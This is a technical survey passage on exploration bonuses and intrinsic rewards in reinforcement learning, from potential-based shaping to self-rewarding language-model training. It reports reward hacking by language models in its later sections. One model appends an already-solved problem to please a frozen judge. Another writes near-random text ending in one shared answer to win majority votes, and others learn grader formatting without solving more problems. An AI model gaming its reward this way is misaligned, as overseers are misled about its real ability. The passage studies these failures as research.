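
| Bonus weight | $\gamma$ | Training steps, plain bonus | Training steps, PBIM | Final episode length, plain bonus | Final episode length, PBIM |
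|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 1.46 million | 1.67 million | 37.3 | 36.4 |
| 0.02 | 0.995 | 2.88 million | 1.67 million | 60.5 | 51.8 |
| 0.025 | 0.995 | 6.07 million | 1.26 million | 62.0 | 51.2 |

At the two larger weights, agents with the plain bonus still made detours of about 10 steps after training. Agents with no bonus or with unnormalised PBIM never learned the task in these two settings. At the smallest weight, PBIM slowed learning, probably because the agent discovered too early that the bonus was worthless.

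A more serious problem in longer episodes is that the penalty needed to cancel a bonus grows exponentially with the delay. At $\gamma = 0.99$, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a penalty of about 23,000. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied PBIM to RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the agent never earned any task reward. The paper also tested cancelling each bonus after a fixed delay. A delay of one step worked best, but it leaves the agent little reason to explore, and the agents still did significantly worse than with plain RND.

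A simpler method, policy-invariant explicit shaping, lowers the weight of the bonus to zero during training. The agent then finishes training on the task reward alone, so it should reach the best policy if it has enough time left to learn. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, when the weight reached zero halfway through training, agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered.

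### Correcting only the bonuses that mislead

PBIM cancels the whole bonus, but an agent can safely keep any part of it that does not change which action is best. The 2025 paper's method, ADOPS, uses separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. If an action is worse for the task than the current policy's average, ADOPS cuts its bonus just enough to keep the action below average in total. If the action is at least average for the task, ADOPS raises its bonus where necessary to keep it at least average in total.

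An agent that goes straight to the goal earns a task return of 5. Waiting one step first would reduce that to 4.5, so ADOPS cuts a waiting bonus of 1 to just under 0.5. It would leave a waiting bonus of 0.3 unchanged.

Now suppose an agent always stays and collects a bonus worth 10. Going to the goal would earn 5, so ADOPS adds a bonus of 5 for going there, which makes the goal only as good as staying. But once the agent sometimes goes to the goal, staying becomes worse than average for the task and loses part of its bonus. The proof that ADOPS preserves the best policies therefore assumes that training never settles on a policy, such as always staying, that a small change would improve.

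ADOPS does not require episodes to end, and it allows the bonus to depend on later actions. However, it needs accurate value estimates, which agents lack early in training. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a variant, ADOPES, that introduces the corrections gradually. Over 20 runs per method in *Montezuma's Revenge*, ADOPES scored significantly higher than plain RND ($p = 0.038$). This is modest evidence, since they tested several variants on a single game. Because the corrections start gradually, the agent also has almost no protection from a misleading bonus early in training.

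### Limiting what the bonus may cost

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, leave the bonus intact but limit how much task reward the agent may give up for it. Their method, EIPO, maximises the combined return on the condition that the policy earns as much task reward as the best possible policy. To enforce this, the agent trains on

$$(1+\alpha)\,r^{\text{ext}} + r^{\text{int}}$$

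and adjusts $\alpha$ as it learns. In the earlier example with $\beta = 1$, staying is worth 10 and the goal is worth $5(1+\alpha)$, so the agent takes the goal once $\alpha$ exceeds 1.

Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as a benchmark. If the policy with the bonus earns less task reward than the benchmark, $\alpha$ rises. If it earns more, $\alpha$ falls and the agent explores more freely.

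If the agent met the constraint exactly, its task return would be optimal. In practice, the benchmark policy may be poor, and the constraint then only discourages the agent from doing worse than that policy. EIPO also estimates one policy's return from the other's data, an approximation that requires the two to behave similarly.

One test used a small map with a reward at the top and objects in a corridor at the bottom. The objects changed position every episode, so the RND bonus for seeing them did not fade. RND agents pursued the objects and earned less task reward than agents without a bonus, while EIPO agents earned the most. The EIPO agents' $\alpha$ fell during the first half-million steps and rose after they found the reward.

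Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They estimated that a run with RND had a 0.49 probability of outscoring a run trained only on the task reward, compared with 0.65 for a run with EIPO. EIPO's probability of outscoring a run whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule was 0.59. A fixed schedule does not suit every game. In *Carnival*, for example, $\alpha$ fell late in training and the score jumped.

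On games where RND was already better than no bonus, EIPO's average was only slightly above the best RND version's, and the uncertainty was very large. EIPO also improved results less consistently when the bonus came from the curiosity module instead of RND. Chen and colleagues kept the same starting value and step size for $\alpha$ with both bonuses, so a designer may still have to tune these for each type of bonus.

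### Separate policies

QXplore and SEE avoid the conflict by giving the bonus to a separate exploring policy. The bonus can then be any size or last forever without changing the task policy's objective. Griesbach and D'Eramo leave the task learner's algorithm unmodified, so the exploring policy affects it only through the data it collects. However, the task policy will find the best behaviour only if the data cover it and the two policies are similar enough for off-policy learning to work.

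Keeping the exploring policy close to the task policy makes learning easier but can also prevent exploration. Chen and colleagues adapted an earlier method that trains both policies and penalises the exploring one for moving away from the task policy. On the games where RND helped, their version scored on average only 1.54 times as much as an agent without a bonus, while plain RND scored 385 times as much. These averages depend heavily on games where the agent without a bonus scored almost nothing, but they suggest that the penalty removed most of the benefit of exploring.

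### A safe final policy can have a dangerous history

All these remedies concern the trained policy's performance on the task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), a longer account of PBIM, states that an agent cannot exploit the bonus once it has converged to an optimal policy. Before convergence, PBIM relies on the agent pursuing the bonus. Similarly, a separate exploring policy can send the agent over a cliff while the task policy learns to avoid the cliff.

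A simulator can be reset after an agent causes damage. Outside a simulator, an agent with a 1% chance of causing irreversible damage in each episode has less than a 1% chance of avoiding it for 500 episodes. Rewarding information gain instead of raw prediction error does not help, because harmful events, such as falling off a cliff, can also give the agent a lot of information.

### Why trying everything leads to destruction or incapacity

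Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the danger follows from a common goal of exploration theory, strong asymptotic optimality. An agent meets this standard if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected return eventually approaches the best available from its current situation. The standard does not penalize past mistakes, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do would improve its expected return.

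The argument assumes that rewards have a maximum and that the agent's real environment offers no way to receive nearly the maximum forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption. Suppose the agent keeps returning to the top of a cliff but has jumped only three times. Its experience is equally consistent with a second environment in which the fourth jump brings maximum reward forever. If the agent never jumps again, it will always fall short of the best return in that environment, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. The same is true of a fifth jump and of any other plan the agent could carry out in a situation that keeps recurring. To guarantee asymptotic optimality, the agent must try every such plan infinitely often.

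If each attempt at one of those plans has at least some fixed chance $\varepsilon > 0$ of destroying the agent, the agent survives $n$ attempts with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. The agent can avoid destruction only if opportunities for it stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such opportunities incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital that does not allow pens. The theorem covers any event, so an accident that harms other people must also either happen or become impossible for the agent to cause.

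A weaker standard, optimality only on average over time, leads to almost the same result. The result then applies to opportunities that make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

Designers could make the No Heaven assumption false by giving an agent maximum reward forever, but the agent could then stop exploring, which amounts to freezing its policy. Cohen and colleagues add that the three main agents known to meet either standard try everything even without the assumption. One of them is Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which explores more when it expects to learn more, even when this lowers its reward.

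A stronger objection is that the standard itself is unreasonable. A person does not need to rule out the possibility that jumping off a cliff leads to paradise. Most theoretical work avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world cannot rely on this assumption. Their result does not show that every agent with an exploration bonus will be destroyed, since most are not guaranteed to meet the standard and may stop exploring. It also does not indicate how long destruction would take.

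An agent that weighs the reward it could lose by exploring may stop exploring. In one example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent initially thinks this change is as likely to happen as not. At the start, trying the second action once raises the expected average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward drops to about 1%, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46. The agent sensibly stops trying it, although it may be giving up a reward of 1 forever.

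### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Most of the time, Mentee takes the actions it currently believes are best. Sometimes it hands control to the mentor, and the more it expects to learn from watching, the more likely it is to do this.

They prove that Mentee's return eventually at least matches the mentor's and that Mentee asks for help less and less often. The proof assumes that the possibilities Mentee considers include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that Mentee gives little weight to the distant future. It also assumes that Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, which leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the expected benefit of asking shrinks to zero.

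A test of an approximate version of Mentee used a 10 by 10 grid in which some squares gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time and others were traps that gave −30 on every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and than all three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

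The mentor has to be trustworthy, and each request takes the mentor's time. If a mentor can recognise dangerous actions, Cohen and colleagues think it would be better to let the mentor block them. Mentee is meant for environments where a mentor avoids dangers without necessarily being able to recognise them. Mentee's guarantee does not cover the steps it takes on its own, so it could still enter a trap that it wrongly predicts is safe.

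## Rewards language models compute from their own predictions

A language model trained on mathematics problems can stop exploring too early or learn to score well without solving them. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward usually comes at the end, when a program compares the final answer with a known one. Each new state is the old text plus the new token, so the model has no unknown dynamics to learn. It can still be uncertain about the reward or about which token it will produce next. Uncertainty about the next token is unusual because the distribution that predicts the token is also the policy that picks it. The model can therefore make its own tokens more or less surprising by acting differently.

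### The group average as a baseline

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to each question, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The average replaces a value estimate, so the advantage is a signed error that measures how much better or worse an answer did than the model's average attempt.

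This error is a learning signal but could not serve as a goal, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero, however well the model does. A model that solves every problem and one that solves none both get only zeros. As *Manifold Bandits* (2026) notes, a group with identical rewards gives the model nothing to learn from. The objective is still to answer correctly, but dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. The same gain in success rate counts about 1.7 times as much on a question the model gets right 10% of the time as on one it gets right half the time.

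### A bonus for surprising answers

Training on correctness alone often narrows a model's answers before it has found better ones. To counter this, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, add a bonus for answers that the model finds surprising. For a question $q$ and an answer $o$ of $T$ tokens, the surprise is

$$B(q,o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

This is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The total reward is

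$$\tilde r = r + \omega\,\min\!\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\Big)$$

where $\omega$ weights the bonus, $\alpha$ scales the surprise, and $\kappa$ limits the bonus to a fraction of the original reward. With rewards of 1 and −1, $\kappa = 3$ and the other two settings at 1, four possible answers would earn the following.

| | Surprise of 0.1 | Surprise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.10 | 1.33 |
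| Wrong answer | −0.90 | −0.67 |

The reward is highest for correct answers to which the model gave a low probability, and lowest for wrong answers to which it gave a high probability. An ordinary entropy bonus cannot make this distinction because it depends on the probabilities of all possible tokens at each step, not on which token the model chose.

The cap matters because the average surprise of a model's own answers is its entropy, which is highest when every token is equally likely. Without the cap, a large enough bonus would favour random text, which would stay surprising however long training went on, as in the noisy-television problem. Even with the cap, a bonus of constant weight left average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks at 48.2%, the same as without a bonus. Keeping the weight high early in training and then abruptly removing the bonus gave 50.6%, and more gradual schedules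 gave results in between.

Dai and colleagues tested a second bonus for training with PPO, which has a critic. Several value heads share one network but learn from different samples of the answers, and the bonus is the standard deviation of their estimates. Like the ensembles in Flennerhag's work, it rewards disagreement, but about values instead of TD errors. With 16 heads, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6%. Two heads brought almost no gain, and four did about as well as 16. The heads disagreed less as training went on, as expected if disagreement reflects a lack of data.

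These experiments used one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on about 17,000 problems from the DAPO collection. On AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, the perplexity bonus raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, which is less than one problem. The chance of solving a 2024 problem at least once in 16 attempts rose more, from 41.9% to 48.5%. Early in training, the model's confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This difference gradually vanished under plain GRPO but lasted throughout training with the bonus.

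### Counting with coin flips

Dai and colleagues had first tried to count how often the model had given similar answers. They turned each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and sorted the embeddings into cells, but most answers landed in the same few cells. (*ExTra* (2026) nevertheless bases its novelty bonus on distances between embeddings.)

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces MERCI, a method that estimates how often a state has occurred without sorting states into cells. Each time a state occurs, MERCI flips 20 coins, scores each as 1 or −1, and trains a second network to predict the results. Because the flips are random, the best the network can do is output the average of all the flips it has seen for that state. After one visit, each coin's average is 1 or −1, so its square is 1. After $n$ visits, the square is $1/n$ on average. MERCI therefore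 uses irreducible error, which traps other curious agents, to measure how familiar a state is. Because the network generalises, it can also estimate familiarity for similar text it has never seen.

MERCI uses $1/n$ as a variance to estimate uncertainty about reward. It adds these variances over the answer's tokens before taking the square root, since adding the square roots would exaggerate the uncertainty of long answers. For 100 tokens with a variance of 1 each, MERCI's method gives 10, while adding the square roots gives 100. MERCI then adjusts the answer's uncertainty for length and compares it with that of the model's other answers to the same question. Only answers with above-average uncertainty get a bonus, and a cap prevents the bonus from turning a negative advantage into a positive one.

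Further filters keep only the most novel tokens in each answer, and only where several occur together. Another filter removes repetition, needless code and rare characters that the model might learn to produce because they earn the bonus.

On six mathematics benchmarks, adding MERCI raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO and from 42.2% to 44.9% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and tested it on Spider, which was not in its training data. There, adding MERCI to GRPO raised accuracy from 74.7% to 78.0%.

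On Spider, the model lost variety even with the bonus. Before training, it solved 94.6% of the tasks at least once in 16 attempts. After GRPO it solved 82.9%, and MERCI raised this to 85.6%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss.

### Choosing problems by the size of the advantage

Advantages can also guide the choice of training problems. In *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) sort problems into categories, such as levels of difficulty, and score each category by the average absolute advantage of the model's answers. They use this score because larger advantages produce larger updates to the model. A separate selector picks high-scoring categories more often and updates the scores after every step.

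If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Weighted by how often they occur, right and wrong answers contribute equally to the average unsigned advantage, which is

$$2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is 1 at $p = 0.5$, 0.6 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.2 at $p = 0.01$. The selector therefore favors problems the model solves half the time, and it moves to harder ones as the model improves.

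The method helped the smaller of two models more consistently. Both were tested on problems harder than those in training and compared with versions trained on randomly ordered problems. The method raised Qwen2.5-3B's scores from 47.9% to 54.2% on an arithmetic game called Countdown, from 28.5% to 34.5% on logic puzzles and from 31.3% to 38.1% on a pattern-finding task. Qwen2.5-7B improved on the logic puzzles but did slightly worse on the other two.

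Like other unsigned errors, this score does not distinguish learning from luck, so a category of coin-flip questions would keep the highest possible score forever. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) instead uses a signed form of learning progress, the model's current accuracy in a category minus a moving average of its past accuracy. The coin-flip category would average zero on this measure.

### Rewarding confidence

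Bonuses and curricula still need someone to know the right answers. A third group of methods drops this requirement and uses the model's confidence as the entire reward. One of them, in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *No Free Lunch*, rewards an answer with

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

which is exactly Dai's surprise bonus with the sign reversed. The hope is that a model tends to be more confident when it is right.

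In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) measure confidence by comparing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution $U$, which makes every token equally likely:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid o_{<t}, q)\big)$$

They call this self-certainty. With only two possible tokens, it is 0 if both have a probability of 0.5, 0.51 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.61 if they are 0.99 and 0.01. It has no upper limit, so the model can always increase its reward by making unlikely tokens even less likely.

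Zhao and colleagues used GRPO with different rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table shows percent accuracy on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | Known answers | Majority answer | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| CRUXEval-O | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |
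| LiveCodeBench | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |

Rewarding self-certainty came close to training on known answers in mathematics and did better in programming, which the model had not practised. It also raised accuracy faster at first, reaching 81.1% on GSM8K after 10 steps, compared with 75.8% for training on known answers.

Much of the early gain from confidence rewards may come from neater answers. *No Free Lunch* reports that accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined. It breaks down the answers of Qwen2.5-3B to the 500 problems in MATH500, a few of which are missing from the counts:

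| Step | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

During the first 20 steps, the model learned to put its answers where the grader looked for them, but it did not solve more problems. By step 40 it solved fewer. (The paper gives the last total as 235, but in its own breakdown that is the number of wrong answers.)

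Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to a shift from too little confidence to too much. At first, the model writes so much hesitant reasoning that it sometimes reaches its length limit before answering. Later it stops reconsidering and uses words such as "but" and "wait" less often. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little because they hesitated less to begin with.

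The decline follows from a feedback loop. When the model produces a likely answer, the reward makes that answer more likely, which raises its reward the next time. A bonus based on counts instead shrinks when an answer is repeated, because the answer becomes less novel. Confidence rewards can therefore lead to the equivalent of a dark room, a fixed text that the model can predict perfectly.

### Freezing the judge

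Zhao and colleagues tested using a frozen copy of the original model to measure confidence. After about 100 training steps, the model being trained learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This extra text was easy for the frozen copy to predict and received a high score, while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the model being trained scored itself, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scoring model during training prevents such exploitation.

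This does not hold generally in longer experiments. According to *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), training on self-certainty collapsed after about 200 steps even for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the most robust model tested. Keeping the judge up to date may remove one way to exploit the reward, but the feedback loop remains.

### When the majority is wrong

Majority voting rewards agreement between answers instead of confidence in each token. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) have the model answer each question 32 times and give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the most common one.

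Suppose the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. In a typical group of 20 answers, that wrong answer appears eight times and wins the vote. Each copy of it gets an advantage of 1.22, while every other answer, including the right one, gets −0.82.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive where this leads. If the majority answer has probability $p$, and $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current model, the best policy for the current reward gives that answer a probability of

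$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

At $\beta = 1$, repeating this calculation after each vote gives the following.

| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% |

The average reward equals the first column, so it rises from 0.40 to 0.93 while the model becomes less likely to give the right answer. Each step of real training moves in the same direction, but only part of the way. A penalty for moving away from the original model, rather than the current one, would stop the process at 64%. Shafayat and colleagues used such a penalty, but its weight of 0.001 was far too small to stop the process.

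Shafayat and colleagues used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems. On two of them, it worked about as well as training with known answers. On the harder DAPO problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question, which maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree.

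### Why wrong votes often do little harm

The example treats one question alone, but a training step combines many. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured the effect of each question on the model's update. At practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A step of majority-vote training still made right answers more likely on 82% of 76 questions where the majority was wrong.

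The errors largely cancelled because each wrong vote pushed the model in a different direction, while the right votes all pushed it in the same direction. Switching 30% of correct labels at random did not change the direction of the average update, although in theory it shrinks the update to 40% of its size. Switching the same share by a rule based on answer length did change the direction.

This explains the early gains and may also explain why the collapse can be so sudden. When a model gives the same final answer to every question, all the questions share that error, so it would not cancel out across questions. Wilson and colleagues found that the two kinds of update agreed closely at every point they examined, but training on known answers still ended with higher majority accuracy on new problems.

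### What delays or prevents collapse

He et al. compared five confidence and majority-vote rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning each one separately. Performance eventually declined in nearly all settings, and even the most stable collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the DAPO problems. Rewarding the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewards that average confidence over tokens led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

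Results depended heavily on the model. With majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a version of Qwen already trained on worked solutions remained stable throughout. He et al. found that base models, which start with more varied answers, collapsed sooner, but *No Free Lunch* found that base models gained more. Both can be true if varied answers leave more room for early improvement but make the majority vote less reliable.

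Training on small sets of problems prevented collapse. Runs of 600 steps remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues offer an explanation for a similar result. On a small set, the model soon gives consistent answers to every question, so all advantages become zero and learning stops. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the model's answers differ, so training keeps rewarding it for finding a way to make them match. In one test with 32 problems, almost all the majority answers were wrong, yet accuracy on other problems improved.

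Shafayat and colleagues also delayed or avoided the collapse in three other ways:

- stopping early, using known answers to 1% of the problems to detect the peak
- training on only the easiest third of the problems
- taking the majority answers from the original model and keeping them fixed

The last remedy fixes the majority answer to each question and rewards only that answer, so the model cannot increase its reward by giving the same answer to every question. In Zhao's experiment, freezing the judge caused the failure because a frozen confidence measure gives a score to any text, and the model can search for text that the measure scores too highly.

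A model can also check its own work on tasks where checking is much easier than solving. In Countdown, it is hard to find a calculation that reaches the target number but simple to evaluate a proposed one. He and colleagues trained Qwen models on these puzzles, using the model's own judgment of each solution as the reward. Around step 200, the judgments became less accurate as the model tried to exploit them, then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising throughout. The method still depended on how well the model could follow instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while the version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.
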